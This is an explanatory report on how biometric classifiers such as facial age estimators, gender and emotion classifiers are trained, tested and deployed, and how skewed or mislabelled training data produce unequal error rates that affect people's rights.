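# How biometric classifiers are trained and used, and how biased training data affects people's rights

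## What a biometric classifier is and how it is trained and used

A biometric classifier is a computer model that assigns a person to a category based on a bodily or behavioural trait. The trait can be a face, a voice, a fingerprint or a way of typing, and the category can be an age band, a sex, an emotion, or "live person" as opposed to a photograph held up to the camera. Face recognition is a different technology that compares face images to decide whether they show the same person, either one to one (a traveller against a passport photo) or one against a database. A classifier can work from a single image and attaches no name to it. Marshalkin (2026) notes in *Position* that the EU's AI Act calls such software a "biometric categorisation system" and lists age among the categories.

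Developers build biometric classifiers by machine learning. They collect examples from people whose category they already know, fit a model to those examples, and then supply it for use on other people. The model's mistakes therefore depend on who was in the collection, how accurately they were labelled and how old the recordings are. If an age check underestimates an adult's age, the adult has to show a passport, which is a minor inconvenience. Mistakes in asylum cases can be more serious. According to POST, the UK Parliament's Office of Science and Technology, the Home Office planned to test facial age estimation for these cases in 2026, with possible advisory use from 2027, and a child whom officials wrongly treat as an adult can lose safeguarding protections.

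### An online age check from start to finish

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites that carry pornography or certain other harmful material to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts facial age estimation as one method. The *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) from Yoti, a British company, describes a system that the company had by then used for more than 850 million checks.

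Yoti took its training images from people who never visit the site, mainly users of its own identity app, whose ages it can verify from official documents. These users can opt out of research use in the app's settings. To fill gaps, the company also gathered age-verified photos in Nairobi, with consent, and bought photos of children whose parents had agreed, each with a month and year of birth. The full collection contains millions of faces, each labelled with an age.

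The developer then trains a neural network on this collection. A neural network is a long series of calculations with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network outputs an age for each training photo, and the training software measures how far that age is from the known age and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the outputs are close to the true ages, and the developer stops changing the parameters and releases the model.

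When a user opens the site, the phone's camera takes a selfie, and Yoti's software checks the light and the angle of the head. A separate liveness check, itself a biometric classifier with the categories "live" and "fake", screens out masks and pictures of other people. The software then finds the face and turns its pixels into numbers, and the network calculates an age from them, say 27.3, in about a second. The site has set its cut-off at 25, so it lets the user in as "over 18". If the estimate had been 23, the site would have asked for a document or some other proof. Yoti states that it deletes the photo at once and does not train on it.

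The network estimated an age, and the site used a cut-off of 25 to infer that the user was over 18. POST gives 25 as a common "challenge age" for services that must confirm a user is over 18. An age estimator with a cut-off is, in practice, a classifier. A developer can also train a model to output yes or no directly, but *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found no gain from doing so. The report comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public test of these algorithms.

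### Enrolling and recognising, training and classifying

Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use*, set two pairs of phases side by side. Recognition systems enrol a person and later recognise that person. Classification systems train on a set of examples and later classify whoever turns up. (Their paper is mainly about law: they argue that EU data protection rules protect people less when a system classifies them than when it recognises them.)

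In one account, enrolment has five steps. The system captures the trait, creates a sample from it, extracts features, builds a template (a compact numerical record of those features) and stores the template for reference. *Biometric technologies and the law* (Ramos, 2025) describes a later stage, in which the person presents a second sample and the system converts it to a template and compares the two templates. Both samples are supposed to come from the same person.

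Training has no such link to the individual. The examples can come entirely from other people, and so, as Bisztray and colleagues observe, most people first meet the system in the classification phase. That phase has six steps, which fit the age check like this:

1. Capture: the camera records the face.
2. Sample creation: the software makes a usable image out of the recording, which for Yoti means a close crop of the face at 720 by 800 pixels.
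3. Feature extraction: the system measures properties of the image that carry information about the category. Such a property is a feature. Engineers used to design features by hand, as Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues recount in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020); a neural network arrives at its own during training.
4. Creation of a probe: the features become the set of numbers that the classifier will work on. With a face network this is usually an embedding, the list of numbers the network makes of a face.
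5. Labelling by the trained model: the model outputs a category, or a score from which a category follows.
6. Decision: the system turns that output into an answer, here "over 18" or "show proof".

A modern network performs steps 3, 4 and 5 in one pass and outputs only the estimated age, so the steps are hard to separate. Some applications add a step at the start. An emotion recognition system, for example, may show the person a video before measuring their reaction.

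Small differences between captured images affect the result. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age-estimation algorithms on the frames of a 60-second video of one person. The estimates varied from frame to frame even while the subject sat almost still, varied more when they talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when they wore thick-rimmed glasses.

The network's parameters no longer change once the system is in use. The age it assigns to a face depends on the ages of the faces in its training data and on which features happened to go with age among them. If few of those faces resembled the user's, the model had few examples from which to learn how such faces age. Yoti's own figures are consistent with this. For women aged 25 to 70, the mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated and true age, ignoring direction) is 2.4 years in the lightest of the company's three skin-tone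 groups and 3.2 years in the darkest; for men it is 2.3 and 3.1. Yoti writes that such differences correlate strongly with how well its training data represent each group. A correlation in a vendor's own data doesn't prove that adding more faces would close the gap, but it is what one would expect if having fewer training examples makes the estimates less accurate.

### Face recognition also learns from strangers

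Face recognition has three phases: training a neural network, enrolling a person, and recognising that person later. The network is nearly always trained on people other than those it will be used to recognise. Hanaoka and colleagues distinguish the training of recognition networks from that of classifiers by their labels, the answers attached to training examples. Age estimators learn from photos with known ages, while recognition networks learn from pairs of photos with identity labels. The recognition network that Marshalkin uses as a baseline, for example, learned from a large collection of identity-labelled faces called Glint360k, and Marshalkin then tested it on three separate benchmark collections. Because recognition networks also learn from training data, findings about biased data in face recognition can help explain how such data affects classifiers, even though the two kinds of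 system make different kinds of errors.

The labels also affect what an embedding contains. A recognition network is trained to give photos of the same person similar embeddings and photos of different people dissimilar ones. An age estimator isn't trained to do this. Marshalkin took embeddings from the inner layers of 14 models, including age estimators, and tested whether they could be used to tell if two photos showed the same person. The age estimators fell orders of magnitude short of official standards for identification systems. Even when Marshalkin trained an extra component on identity-labelled faces to extract identity information from the age estimators' features, results on the harder benchmarks stayed poor. Marshalkin discloses that he works for Sumsub, a vendor whose own age estimator was among the models. Sumsub has an interest in the finding, since the legal duties on age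 checks depend partly on whether age estimators can identify people.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A score is the number a model outputs, which the system then turns into an answer. In the age check, the score is the estimated age; in face recognition, it is the similarity between two embeddings. The system gives a positive answer when the score is at or above a set value, called the threshold.

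"Positive" has no fixed meaning, which causes confusion. Yoti's white paper, for example, uses it in two ways. In the summary, a true positive is a 17-year-old whom the system correctly estimates to be under 21, but a few pages later it is an adult whom the system correctly estimates to be over 18. In this report, a positive answer in an age check always means that the system judged the person to be old enough.

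The false positive rate is then the share of people under the legal age whom the system passes. The false negative rate is the share of people over the legal age whom it fails to pass. With a legal age of 18 and a threshold T:

false positive rate = (people under 18 with an estimate of T or more) ÷ (all people under 18)

false negative rate = (people 18 or over with an estimate below T) ÷ (all people 18 or over)

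Yoti publishes test results by year of age, which can be used to estimate counts for the ages just below and just above the line at a threshold of 25.

| True age | Estimated 25 or over: passes | Estimated under 25: must show proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 14 (false positives) | 10,403 (true negatives) | 10,417 |
| 18 | 34 (true positives) | 9,032 (false negatives) | 9,066 |

The false positive rate among the 17-year-olds is 14 ÷ 10,417, or 0.13%, and the false negative rate among the 18-year-olds is 9,032 ÷ 9,066, or 99.6%. The check hardly ever lets a 17-year-old through, but only by requiring proof of age from nearly every 18-year-old. Adults well past 25 need to show proof much less often. Hanaoka and colleagues put the false negative rate of Yoti's July 2025 entry at about 9%, averaged over all ages from 18 to 71, on photos from US immigration offices.

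The false positive rate of 0.13% is the share of 17-year-olds who pass the check. Of the 48 people in the table who pass, 14 are under age. That is 29%, a much larger figure because it is a share of the people who pass rather than of all the 17-year-olds checked. It would fall quickly if the table included people in their thirties.

An error rate also depends on how the model is tested. On the immigration-office photos, the same Yoti entry passed 6.7% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, roughly fifty times the rate in the company's own test. Part of the gap may come from who was in each test, since the NIST figure gives equal weight to both sexes and six regions of birth. Yoti attributes its better figures largely to the images. It trains and tests mainly on closely cropped selfies, while the immigration photos are smaller and come from other cameras. Both numbers date from mid-2025. NIST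 updated its test again on 15 May 2026, and errors and demographic gaps fell among the newest algorithms, according to the trade-press report Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

Face recognition has its own error terms because errors are counted per comparison, not per person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that the system wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold for a match lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so testers fix one and report the other. According to Marshalkin's summary, US federal guidelines for identity checks require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%.

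Database searches are also measured by the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. This rate can be far higher than the false match rate because each search compares one face with many others. A system that wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people will produce, on average, one false match each time it compares a face with those of 10,000 strangers.

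A demographic differential is a difference in any of these rates between groups defined by age, sex, race or a similar trait. Drozdowski and colleagues distinguish differences in two groups' scores from differences in the decisions they receive at a particular threshold. Scores can differ without much effect on decisions if the threshold lies far from where most scores fall.

### What can go wrong in training, and who is involved

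Bisztray and colleagues name three problems that can arise during training and later harm people's rights. Sampling bias means that the people in the training data differ systematically from the people the system is used on. Overfitting means that the model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new people. Temporal bias, or temporal drift, arises when people, cameras or uses change but the model still reflects older data.

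These problems may not show up if the developer looks only at the training examples, because an overfitted model can do very well on them. For this reason, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) says that training data and testing data must be kept strictly separate. The study adds that test data must also be diverse, since a test set with the same gaps as the training set can hide the tool's poor performance for some groups.

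This report refers to four parties throughout. The people in the training data supply the faces the model learns from and, knowingly or not, the standard it uses to classify others. The developer collects and labels their data and trains the model. The deployer, such as a website, chooses the model and the threshold and acts on the result. The person classified, whom data protection law calls the data subject, receives that result. One person can fill two of these roles, as when a Yoti app user who did not opt out later visits a site that uses Yoti's check, but the roles need not overlap.

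The company responsible for using a classifier may not know how it was trained. When a client checks its users' ages, Yoti describes the client as the data controller, which decides why and how to process the data and must have a legal basis for doing so. Yoti describes itself as a processor acting for the client. A person whom the check turns away will usually complain to the client's website, which has probably never seen the training images.

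## Choosing whose data to train on

Training a biometric classifier usually requires data from thousands of people, and sometimes millions. Developers typically choose a source of recordings, collect them, and run software to find the face or voice in each one. They then discard the recordings where the software fails, label the rest, and set some of the people aside for testing. Sampling bias can enter at any of these steps, often without anyone deciding to leave a group out.

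### Where the recordings come from

Early researchers borrowed photographs from the police or took their own. Woodrow Bledsoe, who first tried to recognise faces by computer in 1964, used a book of mugshots. The US government paid for 15 photography sessions in the 1990s to create FERET, a dataset of 14,126 images of 1,199 people. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) reconstructs this history from 133 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019.

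Government archives are much larger. By 2013, NIST's test of commercial face recognition used 30.2 million photos of 14.4 million people, and some of the test data came from a State Department archive of Mexican visa applicants. But an archive covers only the people an agency deals with. Mugshots over-represent whichever groups the police arrest most, and a visa archive leaves out everyone who never applied. Officials also tend to photograph people from the front and in even light, so their pictures give a model few examples of the shadows and tilted heads found in selfies.

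Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007 with more than 13,000 news photographs, was the first face dataset collected from the web. Other researchers then scraped Flickr, YouTube and Google's image search, often without asking the people pictured. Web photos are cheap and varied, but famous people are overrepresented in them. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, point out that politicians may be older than most people and actors better looking, and that professionals usually take their pictures. Searching instead for a phrase such as "Asian boy" may return only stereotypical faces. Rich countries are also overrepresented. According to a comparison in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), an estimated 89% of images in COCO, a widely used set of scraped everyday scenes, come from high-income countries and 3% from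 Africa.

Volunteers are a fourth source, and they select themselves. The app users who supply most of Yoti's training images, for example, all own a smartphone, hold an official document and were willing to show it to a company.

### Who drops out along the way

Camera requirements can exclude people from a dataset. Xiang and colleagues built FHIBE (the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), a dataset of faces and bodies, for Sony AI. They accepted only pictures from digital devices released since 2011 with at least eight megapixels, a sensible rule for image quality that also excludes people with cheaper phones. Lighting can also put a group at a disadvantage. Drozdowski and colleagues list illumination and image resolution among the conditions that affect biometric algorithms. If a developer photographs one group in daylight and another in dim rooms, the model learns about the second group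 from worse pictures.

Next, software looks for a face in each image, and the developer normally discards the images in which it finds none. When Xiang and colleagues tested a detector called RetinaFace, it missed people who use "he" more often than people who use "she". A lack of visible hair was a significant part of the reason, since many of the men were bald. A developer who cleaned a collection with this detector would probably lose bald men at a higher rate than other people. Another detector would lose other groups more often, since the groups with the worst results differed between detectors.

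Some datasets exclude people deliberately, for good reasons. FHIBE includes only adults, because the people pictured must be able to sign a contract, and it excludes adults whose disability or illness could leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse. A dataset with these rules contains no 17-year-olds, so it cannot be used to train an age check to tell them from 18-year-olds. It also contains few of the disabled people whose faces or speech may differ most from the average. FHIBE also has few older people, although its makers wanted an even spread of ages and the companies recruiting for them offered higher pay for older subjects.

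Other groups are left out because they are small. Kärkkäinen and Joo planned to include Native Americans and Pacific Islanders in their dataset, but dropped both categories after finding very few examples. A race classifier trained on that dataset has to assign a Native American person to one of the seven remaining groups.

### A collection of celebrity voices

Losses of this kind can pass from one technology to another. In *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, Hutiri and Ding (2022) studied speaker verification, in which a system compares two recordings to decide whether the same person is speaking. This is the voice counterpart of one-to-one face recognition, so their findings concern recognition, not sorting people into categories.

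Much of the research in this field relies on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity voices from YouTube. Its makers took a list of names from an existing face set, downloaded videos of those people, and kept a clip only if face recognition software confirmed that the celebrity was speaking. A celebrity whose face the software failed to recognise was therefore left out of the voice data. The finished set has no record of these exclusions, so it is hard to tell how many people were left out or who they were.

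Hutiri and Ding then tested two ready-made networks trained on almost a million VoxCeleb clips. Of the 5,994 speakers, 61% were men and 29% were US nationals, the largest nationality. The larger network, with one threshold for everybody, performed worse than average for women of every nationality except American. American men had about average error rates. For Indian women, the false positive rate was 13 times the average and the false negative rate was 1.3 times the average. A bank that relied on this network to recognise callers would turn an Indian woman away somewhat more often than other customers, and would be far more likely to accept somebody else's voice as hers.

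The skewed training data are a plausible cause, but the design of the model also matters. The smaller network, trained on the same voices, had wider gaps between men and women for some nationalities and a narrower one for Norwegians. The test data, which also come from VoxCeleb, contain too few Italian, German and Irish women for reliable results.

Most speakers in the VoxCeleb dataset are between 20 and 50, but much older people already use speaker recognition. In Mexico, senior citizens can use it to prove by telephone that they are alive, which they must do to receive their pension. Hutiri and Ding don't report whose voices that system was trained on, but a dataset like VoxCeleb would be a poor choice.

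### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

A classifier can serve a group badly because its training data contain too few of the group's members, or because the members included are unlike the people the system will be used on. A developer can fix a shortage by collecting more of the same kind of data, but that will not help if the examples are unrepresentative.

An estimated 77.5% of the faces in LFW are male and 83.5% are white, according to a figure cited in *Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025). Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a sex classifier on a version of LFW with extra labels and tested it on photos from other sources. It was right for 94.6% of white men but only 43.2% of Black women, which is worse than random guessing between two options. A classifier trained on CelebA, a larger set of celebrity photos with more women than men, made more errors on men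 instead. It was right for 93.9% of East Asian women but only 65.3% of East Asian men.

Dong and colleagues give an example of the other problem. They tested a sex classifier trained on 47,000 photos, 49.5% of them of women. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, it classified 97.9% of the men correctly but only 48.6% of the women, labelling the rest as men. After the researchers trained it further on a mixture that included photos from the same East Asian collection, it classified 96.4% of the women correctly. Apparently, the women in the original photos did not represent the women in the test well. However, the added photos also matched the test photos in camera and style, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the faces themselves.

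### What the standard face sets contained

For years researchers trained and compared their systems on a handful of public collections, which were less varied than their size suggests. Kärkkäinen and Joo cite a finding that about 80% of the faces in most large sets had lighter skin. IJB-A was made for a face recognition contest that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2015. With its two successors, it grew to 138,000 face images and 11,000 videos of 3,531 people. The organisers avoided people who appeared in two popular training sets, but still chose celebrities and internet personalities. While preparing their 2018 audit *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up most of IJB-A and of Adience, a set of Flickr photos for training and testing age and sex classifiers. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft released in 2016 for training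 recognition networks, was far bigger. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts it at about 10 million images of about 100,000 people, some of whom were not celebrities.

The best reported face recognition accuracy on LFW rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% about a decade later, according to *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021). In 2019, a disclaimer appeared on LFW's website, warning that the dataset lacked diversity and should not be used to conclude that a commercial system was fit for sale.

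Simple arithmetic shows why an average over a lopsided collection can mislead. Suppose that 98% of a system's users belong to a group with an error rate of 1%, and the other 2% belong to a group with an error rate of 20%. Then:

overall error rate = (0.98 × 1%) + (0.02 × 20%) = 0.98% + 0.40% = 1.38%

Out of 100,000 users, 1,380 get a wrong answer. The small group makes up only 2% of the users but accounts for 400 of those errors, or 29%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 98.6% accuracy, and would have little reason to change anything for the small group as long as the overall figure was the goal. Halving the large group's error rate would remove 490 errors, while eliminating every error in the small group would remove only 400.

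### FairFace, FHIBE and synthetic faces

Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to correct the racial skew. They labelled 7,125 faces drawn at random from a public archive of 100 million Flickr items and used them to estimate the racial mix of each country's photos. They then took more photos from the countries that would even out the total, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. FairFace has 108,501 images in seven racial groups. A sex classifier trained on it correctly classified 91.7% of Black women in the outside photos, compared with 43.2% for the one trained on LFW. Even when they cut FairFace to 9,000 images, fewer than LFW has, the classifier trained on it was more accurate overall than the ones trained on LFW and on the much larger CelebA. The makeup of a collection evidently matters as well as its size. The section on training discusses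 whether balancing the data closes the gap between groups.

FairFace has weaknesses too. Its labels for race, sex and age come from paid strangers who judged each person from the photo. The dataset is also balanced mainly by race. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged FairFace's nine age bands into five and found the set uneven by both race and age. An age classifier trained on FairFace picked the right band for 80% of children under ten but only 46% of people aged 50 and over, though part of that difference may be because a child's age is easier to see. The photographers licensed the photos for reuse, but Xiang and colleagues call it a mistake to think that such a licence settles the question of privacy for the person in the picture.

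Sony AI went further to get consent for its FHIBE dataset. It hired data companies to recruit people who sent in pictures of themselves, described their own age, ancestry and pronouns, and signed a form that explained the risks. The people pictured earned at least the local minimum wage, and the median pay was twelve times that wage. The dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and 45% of the images are from Africa.

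The recruiters had delivered 28,703 images to get there. Sony rejected 5,855 of them, one in five, over faulty consent or copyright forms, and another 6,868 for poor quality or not meeting the specifications. It removed 3,848 more because it suspected the sender was not the person pictured. These images were more likely to show older and lighter-skinned people, and the researchers suspect that higher pay for hard-to-find groups led some people to send pictures of strangers. The images cost about $308,500, and the checks, legal work and platform another $450,000. That comes to roughly $74 for each published image, not counting the salaries of 25 staff.

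Because of that cost, FHIBE is a small collection, and Sony offers it for testing only, with a narrow exception for methods that detect or reduce bias. The terms of use, set out in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), also prohibit using it to evaluate tools for biometric categorisation or emotion recognition. A company can therefore use the best-documented dataset collected with consent to check a face detector, but not an age or emotion classifier.

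Developers can create synthetic faces instead of recruiting people to photograph. They can render the faces from three-dimensional models of heads, or train a generative network on real photographs and have it produce new ones. Either way, they choose how many faces of each kind to make. But a generative network's output is limited by its training data. If that data included few elderly Black women, the network may produce thousands of pictures that are variations on those few. Synthetic faces are also hard to label for age estimation, because they have no date of birth behind them, as a real photo can, only the age somebody set in the software. Xiang and colleagues raise a similar objection to using synthetic images in bias tests, arguing that they miss the nuances of real settings.

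### What each choice costs, and whom

| Source | Coverage | Cost | Position of the people pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped | Very large, with natural variety, but tilted towards celebrities and rich countries | Low per image | Usually nobody has asked them, and most will never know |
| Consented | Can reach neglected regions; often leaves out children and some disabled adults | High: $10.75 for every image submitted to FHIBE, before checks | They know the purpose and may be able to withdraw |
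| Purchased | Whatever the buyer specifies and the seller can find | A fee, higher for groups that are hard to recruit | Depends on what the seller told them |
| Synthetic | Any mix on demand, within what the generator has learned | Low per image once the generator exists | No one sat for the picture, but real people's photos may have trained the generator |

These categories overlap. FHIBE was collected with consent and also purchased, and the one-in-five failure rate for its paperwork is a reason to inspect a seller's forms before relying on them. Consent can also make a collection less realistic. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand close to the camera, in the middle of the frame. On many tasks, models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets.

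For the people pictured, the biggest difference between the sources is the right to withdraw. Someone in FHIBE can ask Sony to delete their images without having to return their payment. Sony promises to handle the request within 30 days, publish a new version without the images, and email everyone who downloaded the old version to tell them to delete it. Under the consent form, withdrawing does not affect software that others have already derived from the data.

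People have little control over photographs scraped into a training set. Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M offline in April 2019, days after the second of two critical reports, saying only that the research challenge was over. Peng and colleagues found copies still available on Archive.org and a file-sharing site. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing the set or its derivatives, they counted 54 uses in papers published in 2020. They also found 21 online code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the repositories released their models under licences that permit commercial use. A company can download such a model and build a product on it without handling the photographs, and deleting the photographs does not change the model's parameters.

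### What a buyer should ask to see

A company or public body that buys a classifier will rarely get the training images, and for privacy reasons it mostly shouldn't. It can ask for a written description of them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard document for the purpose, and Hutiri and Hoag's sheet for FHIBE is a detailed example of one, with its exclusions stated openly. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) adds that users should look out for withdrawn collections and uninformed consent. Quite apart from the legal duties on data quality, a buyer could reasonably request the following:

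- The source and date of every collection, including those behind any ready-made model that the developer started from. A vendor may know its own photos well and have no idea what the downloaded network learned from.
- Counts by age, sex and skin tone or ancestry in combination, since a set can be half female and still contain almost no older Black women. The counts should cover people as well as recordings. In one VoxCeleb test set there were 82 women for every 100 men but only 72 clips of women for every 100 of men.
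- The number of images the developer discarded at each step, the reason, and which groups lost the most.
- The cameras and lighting, compared with those where the buyer will use the system.
- The wording of the consent form, and what happens to the data and to the model when somebody withdraws.
- A list of those whom the developer left out on purpose. If a shop wants to check the ages of teenagers, it needs to know whether the model ever saw any.

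Some vendors can't give the counts. As *Datasheets for Datasets* points out, finding bias often requires demographic labels that the makers of a collection don't have, sometimes because they were protecting the privacy of the people in it. If a vendor does supply counts, the buyer should ask whether the people pictured gave their own demographic labels or somebody guessed them from the photos.

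## Labelling the training data

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples, whether or not they are correct. If annotators (the people who label the recordings) label a 17-year-old as 20, training moves the model's estimates closer to 20 for that face and similar ones. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the same annotators labelled the test photos, because the model's wrong answer will match the wrong label.

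A guessed age is the sum of three parts:

label = true age + shared error + random error

Random error varies from photo to photo and makes labels too high about as often as too low. Shared error, or label bias, pushes the labels of a whole group in the same direction. Suppose annotators overestimate the ages of one group's teenagers by three years on average, and their guesses vary around that average with a standard deviation of six years. A model learns roughly the average label for faces that look alike. Over 100 such faces, the random error in that average is typically 6 ÷ √100 = 0.6 years, and over 10,000 faces it is 0.06 years. The shared error is three years in both cases, so collecting more data does not reduce it.

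More data can't fix a category that doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. If annotators can choose only "male" or "female", they can't correctly label somebody who is neither, however careful they are. And even if ten annotators agree that a face looks angry, the person may not have been angry.

### Recorded ages and guessed ages

Dataset makers ask people their age, infer it from other sources or guess it from the picture, according to *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021). Yoti's document check is a strict version of asking. Some makers inferred age loosely, by searching the web for a celebrity's name with the word "young" or "old" and using the results. Nobody can find out the true age of the people in most photos scraped from the web, so the makers guess.

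The APPA-REAL dataset has each person's real age and the average of many strangers' guesses, 38 per photo according to *Auditing ImageNet* (2019). Averaging 38 independent guesses cuts the random error to about a sixth but doesn't remove the errors that most people share. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) recounts that people tend to guess too high for the young and too low for the old, and that heavy drinkers and smokers look older than they are. People also overestimate the age of someone who is smiling. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, found that such biases are stronger in AI age estimators than in people.

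Guessed labels are one possible source of these biases, but the evidence is inconclusive. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports that its model had an average error on APPA-REAL of 4.75 years against real ages and 4.22 years against guessed ages, and treats this as confirmation that the model tracks perceived age. But a photo shows how old someone looks, so any method that works from photos should predict perceived age more accurately than real age. Age estimators also tend to give answers too close to the middle of the age range, which by itself leads them to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's.

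Guessed ages can be useful as training labels. *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019) describes a network that estimates how old a person looks, then corrects for sex, expression and makeup to predict their real age. This worked better than training directly on real ages. The developer still needs some real ages to train the correction.

Annotators' backgrounds can also affect how they label images. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), 84 of the workers who labelled the images answered a survey about themselves. About 74% were from the United States and 20% from India, 88% were aged between 30 and 64, and 14% had one of the three darker skin types on a six-point scale. People may be worse at judging faces of a kind they seldom see. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) acknowledges that its identity labels may contain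 more mistakes for Asian faces because the co-author who labelled every image lives in Europe.

### Sex and gender judged from appearance

Most research on classifying gender from faces has assumed that there are two genders and that a person's gender can be seen. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 in leading computer vision venues. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, 72.4% as something a person cannot change, and 60.3% as a matter of physical features. When one team found a face tagged as female that didn't fit their expectations, they wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig", and they don't seem to have considered that the label might be right.

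Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, measured how this affects transgender people. They collected 2,450 Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own pictures, using only clear photos of a single face. They ran the photos through commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. The table shows the share of photos for which each service's gender label matched the hashtag.

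| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

Accuracy was necessarily zero for the remaining hashtags, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary, because the services returned only "male" or "female". The fault is in the categories, so better photos or more of them would not change the result.

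Better training data could in principle reduce the errors for trans men and trans women. Scheuerman and colleagues think the companies had trained on few or no transgender people, but they tested the services from outside and could not inspect the training data. The hashtags are also an imperfect guide, because a trans man may tag his photo #man. Those who use #transman have chosen to mention that they are trans, and they may look different from trans men in general. All of the figures describe the services as they were in 2019.

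Defenders of such classifiers often argue that some uses need only apparent sex. *Auditing ImageNet*, for example, used a classifier to estimate how many men and women appear in a huge image collection, and stated that two classes do not represent transgender identities. The estimates did not change how anyone in the pictures was treated. But the classifier was right for only 91% of faces in a test, and it made more mistakes on women and on the youngest and oldest people, so the estimated counts would be skewed.

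Keyes also mentions a proposal to speed up face searches by checking only database photos of the same sex. The label doesn't have to be true as long as a person gets the same one in the search photo and the database photo. But the search would fail for someone whose appearance had changed between the photos, as it does for many people who transition. The argument that labels needn't be true is weakest when the system acts directly on the person it classifies. Keyes describes, for example, proposals for a camera at a bathroom door that alerts an operator when somebody of the "wrong" gender walks in.

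Using a classifier to label photos, as the ImageNet audit did, adds a risk if another model then trains on those labels. Dong and colleagues had their sex classifier label the FairFace photos, then trained it further on the labels it was most confident about. In a test on mostly East Asian faces, the share of women it classified correctly rose from 48.6% to at most 65.4% after one round. Training with human labels on the same photos raised it to 79.7%. When the researchers repeated the self-labelling with only the Black faces from FairFace, the share fell from 48.6% to 43.7%.

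### Do faces show what people feel?

Emotion classifiers usually learn from photos that other people have labelled by expression. For AffectNet, one of the largest collections, annotators labelled about 300,000 images as neutral or as one of seven expressions, including happy, sad and angry. A model trained on these labels can at best learn to predict how an annotator would label a face. It can detect what the person feels only to the extent that facial expressions reflect feelings.

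*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research on six emotions and concludes that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. One of its main sources is an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes. The correlation between expression and emotion was 0.32, which means that one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

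A classifier has to infer anger from a scowl, which also requires knowing how often people scowl when they are not angry. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report this. Some evidence from smiles suggests that people may often make an expression without feeling the emotion associated with it. Among winning judo fighters, the smile that psychologists associate with real joy depended more on whether the winners were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

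Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) updated the analysis behind the 19% figure. Looking separately at studies that had coded complete expressions, muscle by muscle, they found an average co-occurrence of only 0.13 between emotions and their predicted expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that their data show a substantial link, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both sides can be right, because a link that is strong by the standards of psychology, where researchers compare averages over many people, can still be much too weak a basis for labelling one person's face.

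Newer work suggests that the usual categories are also too coarse. *More than just smiling* examined 22 positive emotions and found 13 distinctive facial patterns, some of them shared by two emotions. Tenderness and triumph, for example, both had a smile with wrinkling around the eyes. Five emotions, including admiration, had no particular pattern. These findings are more encouraging for expression research than the 2019 review, since faces evidently carry more information than six categories can hold, but a classifier that labels every smile "happy" misses that information.

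### Posed faces and onlookers' labels

Many faces in training sets show a posed emotion rather than a felt one. Barrett and colleagues report that people asked to pose an emotion make the expected face much more consistently than people who feel it. In *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) conclude that posed pictures can only show how observers respond to a face, because there is no felt emotion to compare the observers' answers with.

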